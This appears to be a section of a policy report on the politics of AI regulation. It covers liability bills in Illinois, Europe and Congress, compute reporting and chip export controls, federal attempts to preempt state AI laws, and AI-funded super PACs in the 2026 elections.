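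Other Illinois bills would have expanded liability. HB 5044 would have made chatbot providers strictly liable for harm their products caused. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, testified for it in May, according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), a column on the politics site Capitol Fax. State Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, proposed making companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information led to physical or financial harm.

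### OpenAI's retreat

An Illinois Senate subcommittee chaired by Cunningham heard the bills on 9 April. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's Global Affairs team testified for it, and a spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI supported "approaches like this".

Anthropic publicly opposed the bill within about a week. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed SB 3261 instead. The shield would have covered Anthropic too, so a simple reading of Wilson's theory would not predict its opposition. Its opposition does fit its 2024 proposal that a developer with a poor safety protocol should share liability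 for a disaster. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and markets itself as the careful developer, and it probably saw some advantage in taking the opposite side.

By 14 April Cunningham was also backing away, writing in an email to Politico that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief".

In mid-May, Niedermeyer told the state senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it moved Illinois towards a common national approach. The company had said nothing about the safe harbor, she wrote, and some people had mistaken its silence for approval. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes her explanation from the newsletter Transformer.

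This is hard to believe, because the shield was the main provision of SB 3444 and the publication duties were conditions for getting it, which left little else in the bill to support. One Capitol Fax reader thought the bill was an opening demand, set as high as possible to leave room for negotiation. That is plausible, and would explain why Cunningham gave up the shield so easily. By then OpenAI had a better route to a common standard in SB 315, the audit bill, which it and Anthropic both endorsed.

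Neither SB 3444 nor SB 3261 received a floor vote. On 22 May, the day after the state senate passed SB 315, they missed a deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee, which decides whether bills can move. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) and its *Senate Assignments* list record this and the return of Rezin's liability bill on the same day. The committee can in principle revive a bill until the next General Assembly takes office on 13 January 2027, a date given by ICCTA (2026), the state's association of community college trustees.

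SB 3261 partly survived in SB 315. Transformer described the two as the same bill, although SB 315 shares its title with SB 3312, another of Edly-Allen's proposals. SB 315 requires audits, as SB 3261 would have, but covers only catastrophic risks and has no rules on children's chatbots. Illinois ended its session having added duties for developers without changing its liability law.

### Europe passed the stricter directive

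In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. The AI Liability Directive would have kept negligence as the basis for claims but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The other proposal revised the Product Liability Directive, a 1985 law that makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products.

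The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024, after the European Parliament approved it by 543 votes to 6. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system does not need to show that its maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. The directive also ends countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. The rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

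The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it did not expect agreement on it, and formally withdrew it that October. Technology trade associations had argued that the directive was unnecessary now that product liability law covered software. Consumer groups disagreed because that law does not cover harms such as discrimination by a hiring system.

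This fits poorly with the explanation based on cost, because the law that passed is in most respects the more demanding one. But the revised directive extended to software a rule that had applied to makers of cars, toys and machines for almost forty years, while the AI Liability Directive singled out one industry. To oppose the revised directive, software companies had to argue for an exemption from a rule that applied to everyone else, and manufacturers that put software in their products had some reason to want its suppliers to share the liability.

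Timing also mattered. Parliament voted on the product law in March 2024, before that year's European elections. By early 2025 the Commission was trying to reduce regulation, and it could easily drop an unfinished bill that many governments had doubts about.

### Two bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Victims, the US attorney general and the states could sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken promise about the product. Developers could not use their terms of service to make customers give up these rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

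Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced the RISE Act that June. It would instead protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes their systems make when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use them to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, details of how the model works, how well it performs and where it fails. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

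The RISE Act is much narrower than SB 3444, and its conditions are more demanding. It also leaves someone to sue, since a patient could still bring a claim against the doctor. Doctors and their insurers could therefore oppose it, because they might end up paying for errors that began in the software. They are also much better organised than future victims of a catastrophe.

Both bills went to Senate committees, and neither has become law.

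### Who was on each side

Wilson's theory implies that a law shielding developers from liability should pass quietly, as client politics, and that a law creating new liability should fail unless it has a champion. Trial lawyers could change both predictions. They often take about a third of what they win for a client, so a $1 billion judgment could be worth more than $300 million to the firms involved. If they fight as hard as the developers do, liability becomes interest-group politics, in which each side can block the other's bills more easily than it can pass its own, and the law doesn't change.

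The outcome in Illinois fits this account better than the list of participants does. At the April hearing, the trade association TechNet warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier". The Software and Information Industry Association opposed a separate bill that would have defined AI as a product. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, the nonprofit that later helped to shape SB 315, was on the other side. The shield's other public critics were Anthropic and legal scholars. Neither Cutinello nor Munis mentions a trial lawyers' association.

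Trial lawyers may have lobbied privately, or may not have needed to. Cunningham told Politico that Illinois had a long history of holding corporations responsible for negligence, and any experienced legislator there would expect trial lawyers to object if that changed. This explanation is a guess, and it is hard to test because it treats the absence of public lobbying as a sign of influence.

Publicity is a better-documented cause. SB 3444 had been in the state senate for two months when Wired reported OpenAI's support on 9 April, and five days later the bill's sponsor was disowning the broad shield. Client politics depends on most people not noticing, and voters can easily understand a bill that protects AI companies after mass deaths. Wisor said that 90 percent of Illinois residents polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An opponent of the bill commissioned the poll and the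 question mentioned no conditions, so the true figure is probably lower, but few politicians would want to campaign for the exemption.

Victims' groups have been more visible where the victims are children. Parents whose sons had died after long conversations with chatbots testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee two weeks before Durbin and Hawley introduced their bill. Liability for chatbots does look like interest-group politics, with organised families on one side and trade associations on the other. Nobody has yet died in an AI catastrophe of the kind SB 3444 described, so no bereaved families could testify against that bill.

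Smaller changes to liability have passed. California's chatbot laws let injured users sue over breaches of specific duties. In 2025 the state also enacted AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. These laws expose companies to much less liability than the open-ended damages in SB 1047 would have. A company can also avoid most claims under the chatbot laws by complying with them, whereas under strict liability even a careful developer might have to pay.

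### What courts can do without a new law

Although all these bills failed, developers can still be held liable. Judges have begun to apply the ordinary law of negligence and defective products to AI. Wisor told the April hearing that at least seven families had sued AI companies after their children's suicides, and Rezin said that some families had settled.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's case against Character.AI to proceed. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product for some of her claims, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A year later, the Software and Information Industry Association made much the same free-speech argument in Illinois, saying that liability for an AI system's ideas would violate the First Amendment. Developers may also try to invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites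 from liability for what their users post. The law probably does not cover text written by a company's own model, and one Illinois bill on companion chatbots would have ruled out that defence.

Victims of a terrorist attack would have a harder case than these parents. They would have to persuade a court that the developer should be liable for someone else's crime, and that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model. Weil and other supporters of new liability want statutes partly because existing law is so uncertain here, which also gives developers a reason to want protection from liability.

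A court could settle some of this before any legislature does. A developer that lost the first billion-dollar case would have a much stronger reason to ask for protection than OpenAI had in 2026, and legislators might be more willing to listen if the company could show that lawsuits threatened its survival. Congress gave vaccine makers liability protection in 1986 after lawsuits had driven several of them out of the market, but it also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines.

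## Compute reporting and chip controls

In most of the cases so far, companies fought expensive duties and tolerated cheap ones. Two federal measures, both the responsibility of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, do not fit that pattern. A rule requiring AI developers to report their largest training runs to the government would have cost them very little, but it was dropped in January 2025 before taking effect. Limits on selling advanced chips to China have cost Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, billions of dollars, yet they are still in force and Congress is close to tightening them.

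### Who would have had to report

The federal reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same as in California's two frontier bills. Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For most language models a good estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the developer trains the model on. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The bureau's proposed rule of September 2024 also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations.

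The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a little over a third of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with the same model.

The rule also covered anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Large training runs usually achieve well under half of their chips' theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

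The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies owned enough hardware to exceed its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected them to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. At $150 an hour, that would cost the industry $750,000 a year, or $50,000 per company if there were 15, which is too little to justify an expensive campaign.

### An order without a statute

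President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they guarded those weights against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order used the term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health.

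Congress had passed no law requiring any of this, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the country's defence. The bureau therefore had to argue that missiles, aircraft and intelligence systems would come to depend on these models, and that the government needed to know whether they were reliable and secure. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, called the Act a "Cold War–era law" and traced Biden's order to worries about societal harms such as discrimination and lost jobs. The order also covered those subjects, which made the defence rationale easier to attack.

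Commerce started with a compulsory survey of developers in January 2024. The September proposal would have required developers to email the bureau every quarter about any training run above the threshold planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The answers would have stayed confidential, whereas the later state laws on frontier models make developers publish much of their safety work.

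The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. Such thresholds can miss small but dangerous models, a complaint Governor Newsom had just made about SB 1047. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The bureau planned to handle those models in a separate survey.

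The proposal was still unfinished in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation also ended the proposed rule.

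Biden's order had also called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. This added to an order Trump gave in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, telling Commerce to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden used emergency economic powers to add the reporting requirement, as he notified Congress in the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023). Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

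By then, the identity checks had been pending for four years. Trump's own order supported them, so weak legal authority is unlikely to explain the delay. The burden on providers may explain some of it. A provider has to check all its customers to find out which are foreign, and that would have been far more work than sending a quarterly email.

### Nobody needed to fight the reporting rule

The reporting rule's serious opponents were politicians, and they objected to Biden's order as a whole. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. Companies do not seem to have been responsible for the rule's end. The largest developers had already answered the survey and stood to save almost nothing without the rule. Think tanks spent staff time criticising it, so it met organised opposition in a weak sense, but nothing comparable to the campaign against SB 1047 that summer.

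A president could repeal the compute reporting rule with a signature, whereas Congress wrote the duty to report releases of toxic chemicals into a statute, which no president can revoke alone. A program could survive without a statute, as the AI Safety Institute did, but developers had some use for a federal office that could test models. The reporting rule gave companies nothing they wanted, most of the public it was meant to protect had never heard of it, and no audit firms or insurers yet earned money from it.

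It therefore seems to have been removed because it had no organised defenders and was part of an order that the new president had promised to revoke. Removing it was easy because no statute required it. Federal interest continued, however. The Congressional Research Service found that Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews contains some tasks similar to those in Biden's order.

### Chip controls, tightened and loosened

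Companies train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. The United States requires a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China, and has changed the limits many times since 2022.

| Date | What the government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips | Tighter |
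| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
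| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the proceeds | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The chip controls involved far larger sums than the reporting rule. When the government restricted the H20, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use, about 90,000 times what a developer might have spent on a year of reports. If cost alone decided which measure failed, it would have been the chip controls.

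Nvidia and its allies won several concessions. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and friendly governments, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the bureau began to review applications for such chips case by case. The 25 percent payment also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. Still, Nvidia never got the controls abolished, and even after the H200 decision it could not sell China its Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer.

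### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips can rent computing power instead. Until November 2026 they could, for example, train a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre without importing any chips. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres supplying companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

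"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Biden's reporting duty began at a cluster about 130 times as large. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that work together, which stops an operator from staying under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

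The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau thinks buyers there might pass them on. This part exempts transactions for qualifying customers with American headquarters, which spares American cloud companies much of the burden. But any operator, American or foreign, now has to know who owns its large customers, which in practice revives some of the identity checks that Commerce had left unfinished.

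The reporting rule still had no legal force four months after the bureau proposed it. The remote-access rule, by contrast, took effect on 19 November, three days after the bureau filed it for public inspection. Companies must already comply with it, though they can comment until January 2027. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau act this quickly. Commerce also used export-control law in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

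The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as closing a loophole in existing restrictions. One odd detail in it is that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Congress was by then investigating Commerce's handling of chip exports, and other parts of the administration may have wanted to take control of the subject.

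### Nvidia and the defence bill

The 2018 Act lets the government control chips but does not require it to restrict any particular chip. Members of Congress who distrust the president's judgement have therefore tried to write limits into law. In May 2025 they introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify a chip's location. Another 2025 bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October. Nvidia lobbied against it, the White House opposed it, and the final text in December left it out.

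Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division reportedly disagreed with their chip supplier, Nvidia, and supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for scarce chips. Anthropic has long argued for strict chip controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors. Because some of the benefits go to particular companies, chip controls are closer to interest-group politics than the reporting rule was.

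In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to the next defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Match Act aims to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections, which probably hurt Nvidia's case more than they helped it.

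Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften these provisions. The administration had helped Nvidia the year before. Companies had similarly lobbied the governors of California and New York after losing votes in the legislature. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the bill because they would harm the American chip industry.

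Reports then suggested that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned in November and returned within weeks. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes the former executive as suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he told senators on 3 December that he had not believed she had such ties, had never given her confidential information, and had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips. But he accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

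Huang also told the committee that Nvidia had developed software to help detect smuggling. In 2025 the company had campaigned against building tracking or shutdown features into its chips. The software may do only part of what the Chip Security Act would require, but it should reduce what Nvidia would have to spend to comply. Similarly, requiring safety frameworks added less cost for developers once most of them had written one.

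Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes three provisions would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. The bill had still not passed on 7 December. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, calling for an immediate vote.

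### How much national security explains

Chip controls have support from people who disagree about almost every other AI rule. The usual explanation for the controls' survival is that they concern national security and few politicians want to be seen helping China. The hearing supports this explanation. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott telling Huang that the committee was "of one mind". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants much stricter regulation of AI in general, but argued that nobody needs to share that view to oppose arming the Chinese military.

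The reporting rule was also a national security measure. It relied on a defence statute, came from the same bureau and covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but this wasn't enough to save it. Chip controls may have fared better because they keep chips from a named rival, while the reporting rule required American companies to report on their own work. A senator who defends chip controls can accuse an opponent of helping China. Supporters of the reporting rule had no equally damaging accusation to make against a company that objected to quarterly reporting.

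The security label also doesn't settle how strict the controls should be, because Nvidia uses it too. Huang testified that the country "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", an argument for selling more chips abroad. Trump allowed H200 sales while the government still described chip exports as a security matter. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported documents showing that the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies. The framing stayed much the same from 2022 to 2026 while policy went back and forth, so something else must explain the changes, most likely trade talks and Nvidia's access to the president.

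The public is more divided on chip controls than Congress is. In a Reagan Institute survey reported by IANS, 57 percent wanted the government to strictly limit sales of the most advanced chips to China, and 36 percent were opposed. That level of support does not normally make a committee "of one mind", so organised defenders probably matter more. Chip controls have a coalition that the reporting rule lacked: senators in both parties who have spent years on the subject, AI developers that want an advantage over Chinese rivals, and think tanks from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safety laws.

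The scandal's effect is harder to separate from the other factors. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (Scissors and Wong, 2026), presents it as an opening for lawmakers, and it looks like a typical focusing event. It cannot explain why the controls exist, since they were already four years old, or why the three measures were in the defence bill by July. But the GAIN AI Act got about as far in 2025, with the same framing, in the same kind of bill and against the same opponent, Nvidia, which had it removed at the last stage. If the 2026 measures become law, the scandal will be the most obvious reason for the different result, though their sponsors could not have counted on it when they drafted them.

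## The attempt to override state AI laws and the money in the 2026 elections

So far, this report has mostly described AI companies trying to stop or soften rules. Many of them also wanted Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws, which is known as preemption. In 2025 they had a sympathetic Republican president whose party controlled both chambers, but by early December 2026 Congress had still not passed such a law.

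### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to that year's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote. The bill used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Senate rules bar such bills from including provisions with little bearing on the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving some federal broadband money.

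At first the moratorium looked like client politics. Developers would gain a lot from having no state rules to follow, while the public would lose protections that few people had heard of, many of which did not exist yet. It also attracted little notice at first, as one provision in a bill of about a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known the provision was in it.

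But the moratorium would also have taken power away from state officials, who were already organised. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and so did 17 Republican governors in a separate letter. Both are small groups with staff, national associations and easy access to their states' senators, so they had none of the difficulty in organising that Olson described. Child-safety groups, unions and consumer organisations joined them.

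Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz that made exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but abandoned it a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost.

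The moratorium had become a matter of interest-group politics, partly because it was so broad. It threatened laws on deepfakes, chatbots, hiring software and singers' voices all at once, which gave the defenders of each law a reason to oppose it together. The 1986 tax reform, by contrast, had combined provisions in a way that gained it a large group of winners.

### The executive order

By November 2025, Republican leaders were trying again, circulating new language to stop states enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to put it in the annual defence bill. That bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats, so it needed at least seven votes from outside the party. Some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, objected again, and the final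 text in December left preemption out.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband programme's funding that is not spent on building networks.

An order like this can pressure states, but cancelling their laws takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made this argument within days. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws that conflict with it, and EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends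 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that a year of federal efforts to override state laws had not produced a statute.

The pressure had mixed results. The White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, criticised AI industry money during his campaign and won a state senate race in June. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it. Illinois passed its audit law. But Colorado replaced its main AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department was suing over the original.

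### What Congress offered in return

The moratorium would have overridden state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's AI commission in the House, told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". In March 2026 the White House published a framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

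Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and part of the state's law on watermarks. It would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, leaving state attorneys general to enforce the federal version.

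The line between development and use is hard to draw. A company could comply with California's restriction on romantic chatbots for children by filtering the finished product or by training the model differently, and might then argue that the state was regulating development. Safety groups similarly complained that the override would reach further than its wording suggested.

The draft had three Democratic sponsors, so offering federal duties won some support from the other party, but it did not win over most of the earlier coalition. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, said the draft turned a floor for state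 laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By that standard, the draft offered little new protection, because three large states had already passed similar duties for frontier developers.

CCIA tried to show that preemption would benefit everyone. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, or almost $1,800 per American. Of that, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If the estimate were right, taxpayers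 would be among the main winners and the politics would be closer to majoritarian, but taxpayers have shown no sign of organising to support preemption.

| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered in return | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May–July 2025 | Stop enforcement of most of them for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Stop enforcement | None agreed | Left out of the final text |
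| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | None | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Override laws on developing models for three years | Safety frameworks and audits | Sponsors moved its frontier rules to a separate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override laws on audits, transparency and incident reports | Audits, outside verification and emergency orders | Not passed |
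| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Override only laws weaker than the federal one | Much the same | Full text not yet public |

Trahan's revision, which she outlined on 19 November, would give companies much less. If federal law allowed a developer seven days to report an incident and New York allowed three, the original bill would let the developer follow the federal deadline everywhere, but the revision would still require it to meet New York's. The revision would remove only state rules weaker than the federal one, which a company that obeys federal law would usually satisfy anyway. Developers would lose their main reason to accept the bill's expensive duties, so they would probably oppose the revised version more strongly.

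The change reflects the November elections, which Democrats won. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says they will control both chambers from January. It predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but says a federal standard is possible. Trump could still veto such a standard. In July, Scalise had told CNBC that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". A bill that leaves the strictest state laws in place falls short of that.

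Preemption also kept failing because its supporters had to pass a law. When companies fought SB 1047, they lost in both houses but needed only the governor's veto. To override state laws, they needed a majority in the House, usually 60 senators, and the president, while their opponents could block the bill at any stage. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the liability shield in Illinois. A company's record of stopping bills is therefore weak evidence that it can pass one.

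### Two networks of donors

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a national framework that overrides stricter state rules. Public First started a few months later in response. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought efforts to override state laws.

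| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| View of preemption | Wants one national framework | Accepts it only with comprehensive federal rules |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
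| Announced fundraising | About $140 million | More than $80 million by June 2026 |

The fundraising totals are larger than what the networks could spend directly on candidates. Tech Influence Watch's *Networks*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, showed that Leading the Future's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million by the summer. The rest of the network's total was presumably in pledges or in an affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Public First has a similar nonprofit, Public First Action, led by Carson and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Anthropic has given it $40 million, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The company barred its donations from being used for elections, but several employees, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have given to the super PACs themselves. Amodei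 gave $1 million.

Public First is funded by Anthropic, a wealthy frontier developer, which partly answers Olson's question of who would pay to defend a diffuse public. Critics quoted by Tech Influence Watch suspect that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its business, though it also supports rules it would have to follow. Whatever its motives, both sides of the contest have organised money, as we would expect in interest-group politics.

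The two networks disagree less than their advertising budgets suggest. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supports the signed version of New York's RAISE Act, for which Governor Hochul negotiated lower penalties and lighter duties (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). It still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, one of the legislators behind the law, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. This fits the pattern in California, where developers objected mainly to the cost of a frontier bill.

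State elections have drawn less attention, although states have written most of the rules. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had gone to them, mostly from Meta and Google, according to figures Jenkins took from the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies. Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates. An amount that would be modest in a Senate campaign can have a large effect in a state legislative race, and fewer voters are likely to notice the spending.

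### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, while Public First and other safety-minded groups spent about $19 million supporting him. He finished a close second to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assembly member, who won 39 percent of the vote.

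The winner, Lasher, also supports AI regulation, which makes the result less of a success for Leading the Future than it appears. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Because the district's voters chose one supporter of AI regulation over another, the result is little evidence of how they would treat an opponent of it.

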